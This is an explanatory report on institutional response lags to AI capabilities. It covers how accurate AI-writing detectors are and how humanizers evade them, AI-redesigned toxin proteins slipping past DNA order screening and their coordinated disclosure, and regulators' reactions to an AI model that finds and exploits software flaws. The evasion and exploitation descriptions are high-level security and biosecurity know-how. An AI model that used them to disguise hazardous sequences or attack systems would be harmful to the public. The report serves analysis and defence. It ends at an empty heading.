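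Turnitin reported in July 2026 that half of all the student work it checked showed at least some AI writing (Times Higher Education, *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin*, 2026). In Australia the figure was 53.6%, and 10% of submissions were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*, 2026). All these figures come from Turnitin, which sells the detector that produced them. The 10% figure is more useful because the detector is less reliable when it finds only a little AI text.

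Some of the latest departures have nothing to do with accuracy, so their dates don't belong in the table. The University of Southampton declined to renew its Turnitin contract in August 2026 over concerns that students' work was being used to train AI, which Turnitin denies, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). University College London was reconsidering its use of Turnitin in November over the same concern, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Arcadia University in Pennsylvania let its AI detection contract end in June because the terms had changed, according to its notice *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

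### The detectors got better

Independent tests from 2025 and 2026 found error rates far below those of OpenAI's abandoned classifier. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by each of four AI models. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages by established writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers, including 306 from 2013 to 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with at least five essays, from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT and the three after it.

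| Test | Human writing | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | News, blogs, reviews, novels, résumés | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction, science | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants' essays before ChatGPT | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Not tested |

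The percentages are false-positive rates. A detector that makes no mistakes on 495 passages could still have a true rate as high as about 0.6%, which would mean wrongly flagging 60 honest students in 10,000. Pangram made no mistakes on 1,992 passages, so its true rate could be as high as about 15 in 10,000. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero in a smaller check of 200 human texts.

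The admissions study is the most relevant to universities because it used essays by applicants to one. Its error rates are the share of applicants who had at least one essay wrongly flagged as AI-written, so the rates per essay must be even lower. Isley and colleagues also found no sign that detectors made more mistakes with international applicants or with those who had taken an English-language test. Because the rates were so low, they had only a few dozen mistakes to compare and could have missed a small bias, though they probably would have found a large one of the kind that worried universities in 2023.

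The same detectors caught nearly all AI text that nobody had tried to disguise. In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors together were wrong in only 3 of 891 verdicts on such text. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed 1% to 3%, depending on the AI model, when they set the threshold at the middle of its scale. Originality.ai did much worse at that setting and missed 37% of the text by Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. A free, open-source detector built on RoBERTa, an older language model, wrongly flagged 95% of the human passages. Detectors differ so much that a university that tried a bad one would have learned little about the good ones.

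### Edited and disguised text

A student who wants to cheat may do more than hand in a model's first draft. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. AI detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, and about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing. Students could do the same with their own old essays, without any special software.

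"Humanizers" are programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. A year later, Karr and colleagues used a different program, Undetectable AI, and both detectors caught fewer than 4% of the rewritten abstracts. This shows that a detector's success against one humanizer may not carry over to another. It doesn't prove that evasion has improved, because the two studies used different humanizers and different texts. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense.

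If all 1,000 cheats in the earlier example used a humanizer this effective, the detector would flag at most 40 of them, along with 100 honest students at a 1% error rate. If only some did, the cheats caught would mostly be those who didn't know about humanizers or didn't bother to use one.

Students who write their own work and ask AI to improve the language face a different problem. Karr and colleagues had a model polish human abstracts, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. They call this honest editing that a university might allow. That is somewhat generous, because they asked the model to make the prose sound more human and to change at least something, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. The flags were arguably correct, since AI had written many of the words. But a university that permits such editing can't use a detector's score to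 distinguish it from cheating, because the score doesn't show who came up with the ideas.

### Do universities that gave up hold an outdated belief?

The University of Waterloo in Canada made the boldest claim, writing in *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) that "there are no products on the market that can effectively identify GenAI", meaning AI-generated work. It cited three studies from 2023 and 2024 as evidence that detectors are unreliable. One was a 2023 test that Jabarian and Imas had cited a few weeks earlier as an example of outdated research.

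Waterloo's claim was wrong as a statement about all products by the time it took effect, because at least one detector could already identify undisguised AI text with very few false accusations. Vanderbilt's forecast that detection would only become harder has also proved wrong for undisguised text. Nobody could fairly expect Waterloo to have absorbed a working paper dated 26 August before September, but other universities have had longer. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) quoted Cornell University in October 2026 as considering it "unlikely that detection technologies will provide a workable solution". The quotation may just come from an old web page, but if it reflects a belief about accuracy, that belief was at least 14 months out of date.

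The decisions themselves are easier to defend. Waterloo was dropping Turnitin's detector, which none of these independent tests included, and its own staff had seen the tool label human writing as 100% AI. It also objected to the price. Lodge and colleagues wrote only that *certain* detection was all but impossible, which is still true. A misconduct panel needs evidence about one student, and a low average error rate isn't enough by itself. The students with the most to hide can also use a humanizer. According to Token Runner, Washington State University found that a third of the AI cases that reached its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

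So universities were probably right to stop punishing students because of a detector's score, but many gave a reason that is no longer true. This matters because that reason also rules out more modest uses of detectors, such as estimating how much AI writing a course receives or deciding which students to invite to discuss their essays. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it will accept, then set each detector's threshold to meet it and compare how much AI text each one misses. They also recommend regular public audits, because detectors, AI models and humanizers all keep changing. The University of Kentucky's guidance to staff similarly treats the accuracy of detectors as something that varies and can change.

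Universities that reject AI detectors tend to overlook the informal staff judgements that replace them. The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned AI but did not screen for it, and in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants. Staff seem to have been acting on their suspicions already. In the two previous years, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjusting for hundreds of other characteristics. When five members of staff rated 100 essays for signs of AI, they rated the AI essay higher in about 70% of human–AI pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPTZero classed as human about a third of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human.

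## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can order it online by sending the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and delivers it within days. Many suppliers first use software to check the order for genes for a toxin or a dangerous virus. In October 2023 two Microsoft researchers found that proteins redesigned by AI could get past this software. They told suppliers more than a year before they told the public, and the first fix took a week or two.

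### What the comparison assumed

DNA contains the instructions for making proteins, which carry out most of a cell's functions. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Some proteins are poisons, and others help viruses infect people.

Screening software compares each order with a database of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for further review, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains. Suppliers also check whether the customer's institution is legitimate and the stated purpose plausible. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces these checks to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations began looking for ways to prevent misuse.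 Competing suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which had more than 40 members in 10 countries by October 2025.

The comparison assumes that a dangerous protein resembles one already in the database, which was reasonable while dangerous proteins came from nature. Suppliers had already had to adapt once, when biologists began routinely rewriting DNA to work better in a particular organism. Because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, suppliers that compared only the DNA had to start comparing the proteins too. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, described this change on a Microsoft Research podcast.

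AI design tools can change the protein itself by proposing a new chain of amino acids that should fold into the same shape as the original and may therefore do the same thing. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compares this to paraphrasing a sentence. Screening software that looks for known sequences can miss the new version.

### Telling the defenders first

Horvitz was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity when he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available tools could disguise a known toxin in this way. They generated thousands of variants of ricin, a plant poison, on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), a summary on Horvitz's own website, says they then approached the leaders of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whose software let the variants through. It dates their first internal report to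 27 October 2023.

American officials heard about it at almost the same time. Horvitz recalls in The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) that Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, came to the workshop and told the researchers they probably didn't want to distribute their paper. An official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, using the computer security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

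Microsoft's security staff suggested handling the problem like a software flaw, with a small emergency team fixing it before announcing it. Wittmann says all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That first fix was probably narrow, because the researchers had tested only ricin. They then tested 72 proteins, 62 toxins and 10 from viruses, to see whether the fix worked more generally. In about July 2024 they told the rest of the consortium and pointed its members to the updated software. A preprint followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025.

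| Date | Months after discovery | Researchers and suppliers | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | Flaw found, two suppliers told, first repair within about two weeks | Biosecurity officials told |
| April 2024 | 6 | Wider testing and repair | Screening framework published |
| About July 2024 | 9 | Whole consortium told | |
| December 2024 | 14 | Preprint | |
| May 2025 | 19 | | Order to revise or replace the framework |
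| October 2025 | 24 | Study in Science | Revision two months overdue |
| November 2026 | 37 | | New policy issued |
| October 2027 | 48 | | New policy due in full force |

The suppliers who knew from the start therefore had a repair more than a year before the flaw became public. The secrecy that kept criminals from learning of the flaw also kept some other suppliers from learning of it. A consortium member outside the initial group waited about nine months, and a supplier outside the consortium may have learned of it only from the preprint.

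The team spent most of the two years deciding what to publish. Some advisers told them never to share such information, while others said nobody could build defences without it. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because readers could not have reproduced the work. The eventual compromise was to publish the findings and let IBBIS decide who may see the sensitive data and software. Horvitz says no scientific publication had handled hazardous information this way before.

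The silence is easy to defend up to July 2024, because many suppliers were still using software with the flaw. After that, legislators and smaller suppliers went months without evidence they could have used. Alexanian says that biologists she spoke to in January 2025 found the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings about AI and biology, because it contained data. A standing group might shorten the delay next time. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (2026), describe an industry body that has already coordinated more than one such response and is setting up a permanent working group.

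It is hard to measure a recognition lag here like the ones for banks and universities, because the starting date is uncertain. The suppliers accepted the problem privately within weeks, and some of their employees put their names to the preprint 14 months later. If the starting date is the month when free design tools became good enough, the suppliers' screening was vulnerable for some unknown period before October 2023, and it was an outsider who noticed. If the capability must include making a working toxin, people without special skill may still not have it. The suppliers would then have a negative lag, which Friedman thought policymakers could achieve only by forecasting trouble. The suppliers also repaired their screening instead of withdrawing it, and no bank has shown it can do the same for voice recognition.

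### Detection before and after the repair

The full study ran about 76,000 designs through four screening tools, entirely on computers. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but let through many of the redesigned ones.

Before the repair, results varied greatly from tool to tool. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged about 23% of the variants and another missed more than three-quarters, though these may be the same tool. For some sets of ricin variants, detection fell to zero. Ticong gives no average across the four tools before the repair, so the average improvement can't be calculated from the article.

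After the repair, the tools flagged 72% of all the variants on average. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, gives the more often quoted figure of 97%, which counts only the variants predicted by computer to be more likely to work like the original protein. If those predictions were right, 97% is the better measure, because a supplier has little reason to worry about a variant that does nothing. But the tools miss more than 3% of the dangerous variants if some of the excluded ones would work.

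In July 2026 most of the same team published a harder test, using short pieces of the redesigned proteins' genes, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four repaired tools worked well enough without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous pieces and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The team concluded that the repaired tools are effective against widely used design software.

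This result calls for caution because many of the researchers work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. They also reused designs from the original project, so the test provides little evidence about AI tools released since. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at Twist and chairs the consortium, had pointed out in October 2025 that the design tools in the study were already two years old, and he wanted somebody to repeat the exercise every six months. Wittmann and colleagues expect comparison with known sequences to become less effective as design tools improve. Its likely replacement, software that predicts what a protein does, was not ready for use.

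### How much danger the gap created

Nobody made any of the 76,000 proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. Wittmann and other researchers instead redesigned harmless proteins and made those. They say the experiment suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both still works and evades the repaired software. This is reassuring about screening now, but less informative about the period before the repair, when a design could evade the software while staying closer to the original.

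Most of the work of making a toxin comes after designing it. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University takes the risk seriously, but says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that producing enough of a working toxin requires expertise, equipment, time and money. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire calls the screening gap something "to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about". Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that attention to software flaws distracts from the larger threat of secret state weapons programmes.

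Diggans offers the most comforting evidence. Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and he thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero". But Twist could refer only orders that aroused suspicion, and a successful paraphrase would not have aroused any. The banks' statement that they had seen no fraud with cloned voices has the same weakness. A low number of attempts is also less comforting when one success could kill many people. David Relman, also at Stanford, praised the study but said it illustrated an enormous problem, and asked how anyone could get ahead of a technology he compared to an accelerating freight train.

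A test of suppliers suggests that poor screening of ordinary orders was a bigger weakness than AI. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites an exercise, which did not depend on redesigned proteins, in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped orders they should have questioned, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. The Microsoft finding probably added less to the risk in 2023 than the label "zero day" implies, because a capable criminal could already exploit this weak screening. If suppliers tighten these checks, disguised proteins will matter more.

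### Rules for the suppliers

OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024, six months after its staff had learned of the flaw. The framework would require anyone receiving federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. According to a notice from Rutgers University, it was to take effect on 29 April 2025. Six days later, a new executive order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) told researchers only that an update would follow.

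The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rules. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers, which have to verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening software, whereas the old framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

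The government's delay is nearly all response lag, in the sense used for the banks. Its biosecurity officials knew about the flaw within weeks. The rules took three years to settle, and they mostly concern whether suppliers must screen orders at all, a question that predates AI protein design.

Progress in Europe is harder to date because it is unclear whether the UK or the EU had binding screening rules in force in late 2026. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) reports that the UK, the EU and New Zealand, like the United States, have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American laboratories.

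### Orders that nobody has to screen

The American policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Ticong reports that some suppliers do not screen at all.

The policy has other gaps even where federal money is involved. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王 2026) summarises a news report in Science. In that report, Kevin Esvelt of MIT objects that the policy exempts the shortest sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is concerned about benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones will have to refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, but the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace machines already in use. Endy calls the move from voluntary to verified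 screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part.

Screening may not have to be universal to be useful. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that risk would fall meaningfully once roughly 80% of commercial suppliers screened their orders, as long as buyers couldn't tell which suppliers didn't. That condition is hard to maintain, because a persistent buyer can try several suppliers. In June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Bills in both chambers of Congress address the gap in screening, and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. NTI wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

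## Banks, regulators and AI that finds software flaws

Banks have usually had weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw in their software before criminals could exploit it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could cut those weeks to hours. The US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met the heads of the largest American banks the same day. Nine months earlier, a Federal Reserve official had given Altman a much vaguer answer about voiceprints. Despite the officials' quick response to Mythos, most of the flaws it found were still unfixed months later.

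### Flaws, patches and the race to attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program should prevent, such as reading other people's data or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method of using that mistake. The program's maker can fix the mistake with a patch, a corrected piece of the program, but the patch protects only the organisations that install it.

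By convention, people who find a vulnerability tell the maker privately and wait 90 days before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. The patch itself helps attackers, because they can work backwards from it to the mistake it corrects, according to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) by the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for dangers to the EU's whole financial system. If an attacker takes *a* days to build an exploit after the patch comes out and a bank takes *p* days to install the patch, the bank is exposed for *p* − *a* days.

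Companies were already taking longer to patch critical flaws. The median time rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*. A researcher at the security firm Dream told Axios that his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a flaw became public. A company that took the median time to patch that flaw would have been exposed to the attacker for more than 42 days.

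Some of the delay is sensible, because a patch can break the system it is meant to fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of over $5 billion to Fortune 500 companies alone. Banks therefore test patches before installing them, as financial regulations require.

In an invented example, a bank tests a patch for ten days, which cuts the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2% to 0.5%. An outage would cost £10 million, so testing saves £150,000 on average. If the chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw is 0.01% a day and an attack would cost £50 million, waiting ten days costs £50,000 on average, and the bank is right to wait. If AI makes an attack ten times as likely, waiting costs £500,000 and the bank should patch much sooner. How fast the bank should patch therefore depends on what it believes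 attackers can do.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic published its evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and build exploits for them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic also compared Mythos with Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

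Using the model also seemed to take little skill or money. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a working exploit by morning. The thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000. Mythos's ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from training specifically for this work, so other companies' models would probably acquire it too.

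Anthropic restricted access for that reason. It wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. The access programme's web page, *Project Glasswing*, lists eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

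Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an independent test within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-protected targets, which presumably include large banks.

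One such attempt would cost about $5,000 to $10,000, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. At three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost $17,000 to $33,000 on average. A real bank would be a harder target, but even several times that sum would be a tiny fraction of the €95 million that Fideuram sent to fraudsters.

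### Officials react within days

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about Anthropic's Mythos model and were taking precautions. Anthropic had discussed the model with American officials before announcing it, which helps explain how quickly the officials acted.

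| Date in 2026 | Days after announcement | Institution | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warned heads of the largest banks |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada | Discussed the risk with major banks |
| 14 April | 7 | Bank of England | Governor said regulators must quickly understand the model |
| 15 May | 38 | UK Treasury, Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | Told firms what they should be doing |
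| 21 May | 44 | New York's financial regulator | Sent two letters of guidance |
| 7 July | 91 | European Central Bank | Demanded action plans from large banks |
| 31 October | 207 | European Central Bank | Deadline for those plans |

British officials moved from questions to advice in about a month. On 14 April the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, spoke of waking up to learn that Anthropic might have found a way to crack open the "whole cyber risk world", according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). The joint statement of 15 May, published by the FCA, said that firms should be able to find and repair vulnerabilities "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale". A footnote said the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations, but the law firm Baker McKenzie, in *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier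 AI* (2026), read it as a clear signal of how the regulator would apply its existing rules.

Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April, 15 days after the announcement, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared British finance "prepared" for such models. The group gave no public evidence that anyone was patching faster. By July, Bailey was warning firms not to treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat.

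American supervisors asked for less in public than their first meeting suggested they might. After a roundtable on 27 April, the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) recorded that firms asked for more consistent rules on reporting incidents, but it recorded no demand that they patch faster. The federal regulator of national banks said in its spring risk report that banks with timely patching and multi-factor authentication would be better placed to cope, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). New York's regulator went further in one respect, addressing one of its letters directly to firms' heads of information security and writing specifically about frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

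The White House concentrated on providing tools. In an executive order, it told agencies to help small banks get security services, including frontier models, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. In July it opened a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. The administration thought the financial sector would probably be among those to benefit most, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

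The European Central Bank (ECB) took the longest to act and asked for the most. In its letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), it told the chief executives of the euro area's large banks to submit a plan with resources, responsibilities and dates. Banks should patch faster, monitor their networks more closely, check their suppliers, protect internet-facing systems first and, over the longer term, replace obsolete technology. The letter sets no time limit for installing a patch, so a bank could comply with a plan that still left critical flaws open for a month.

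Buch also told banks to deal with weaknesses that supervisors had already pointed out, some of them in a 2024 stress test. These banks were evidently slow to respond even before Mythos, for reasons that had little to do with what anyone believed about AI. The ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up the banks' technical staff. Canepa, reporting for Reuters, contrasted the ECB's deadline with Bailey's remark that "It's not about issuing edicts" and with a speech in which Bowman favoured a lighter touch for lower-risk uses of AI.

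European banks were preparing for Anthropic's Mythos model without being able to try it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told them in May that "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Large American banks, meanwhile, were using Mythos to find scores of weaknesses in their own systems. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some EU institutions, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. Anthropic then suspended access, citing American export controls, according to the ESRB. Euro-zone banks were still excluded when the ECB sent its letter in July, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

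Officials acknowledged the problem before ordinary criminals could use Mythos, so by the definition used here their recognition lag was negative. A stricter measure could start with Opus 4.6, which anyone could already use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that it was finding serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Officials had said little about that in public, so their lag in recognizing that AI could find flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, may have been a few months.

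### More flaws than people could fix

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical in those projects. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved the rating.

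Repairs lagged far behind. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) quoted the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard in May. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck audited Anthropic's records again when the project was almost five months old (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic | 22 May | About the start of September |
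|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on the dashboard |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 8% or 17% |

Garrity could not reconcile the two September counts of patched flaws. On either count, maintainers had repaired fewer than one in five of the flaws they knew about, and about 90% of the candidate flaws had not reached them. Anthropic says that people have to check each finding before reporting it, and that this is what limits the pace. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

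Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. If the average covers only patched flaws, the true average is probably longer.

Organisations with paid staff to fix their own code did better than the volunteers, and were already benefiting from AI's ability to find flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker, publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

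Banks have to install the patches this repair work produces. The number of critical vulnerabilities published worldwide rose from about 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, who warn that the count also reflects a growing software industry. Suppose a bank uses a tenth of the affected programs and takes 43 days on average to patch each flaw. The increase would raise the number of critical flaws it has open at any time from about 43 to about 86, unless it patched twice as fast.

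Nobody has published figures showing whether banks sped up. Verizon's figure of 43 days covers companies in general in 2025, before Mythos. Until comparable data for 2026 appear, the best evidence is the report that large American banks were rushing to fix the flaws Mythos had found. Counting from April, the response lag was at least eight months by December.

Attackers seem to be getting faster. A chart in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), shows that the average time from a flaw's publication to the first confirmed attack has fallen markedly since 2018, while the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication has risen sharply. The chart may exaggerate the fall. If it groups flaws by year of publication, those from early 2026 can only have added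 short delays to the average, because slower attacks on them have not happened yet. This objection applies less to the rise in same-day attacks.

Experts told Axios in July to expect a gap over the next two to three years between when attackers start to automate and when defenders see the gains. Anthropic and the ESRB likewise expect defenders to benefit more in the end. None of them uses data to estimate when that will happen, and Mozilla's experience suggests that the gap will be much shorter for some defenders than for others. Bailey warned in his July letter to a parliamentary committee (Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*) that patching much faster to close the gap could itself cause errors and outages across connected systems, even if nobody attacked them.

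### Did officials overreact to a company's account of its own product?

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, attributed much of the alarm to good marketing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that the company expected people to trust figures it would not explain.

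Later evidence supports some of this. Garrity compared the ratings of flaws that both the model and the maintainers had assessed, and found that the model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in showing that raw AI findings need expert sorting, but anyone can check the ledger. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got five findings from Mythos, of which only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model had found more than earlier AI tools had.

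Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to settle the dispute. It combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks later, was about three months ahead of that trend. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

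Epoch AI's view on finding flaws was closer to Schneier's. Serious vulnerabilities reported at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also started spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. Epoch AI thought the new model's practical advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and prioritising fixes better than in finding flaws.

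Officials did act on the company's word at first. Bessent and Powell met the banks six days before AISI published its test. By May, officials no longer had to rely on the company's word. In his July letter, Bailey noted that success in a simulation does not prove that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank, and that the best models were expensive and restricted. He then argued that these limits would not last, partly because open-weight models would catch up.

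The sceptics' best point is that cheaper public models could already find most of what Mythos found. If that is true, criminals could use those models too, which weakens the sceptics' conclusion because it gave supervisors more reason to press banks. It would also mean that officials had paid too much attention to one product. That criticism does not apply to Buch's letter, which describes a long-term shift that is not "tied to any single tool".

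A false alarm would also have done fairly little harm. Supervisors mostly asked for faster patching, better access controls and replacement of obsolete systems, which banks needed with or without Mythos. The British statement added no rules. The requests mainly took up security staff's time. Officials are easier to criticise for asking too little. The ESRB had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), but almost four more months passed before the ECB's plans were due.

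### The attacks of autumn 2026

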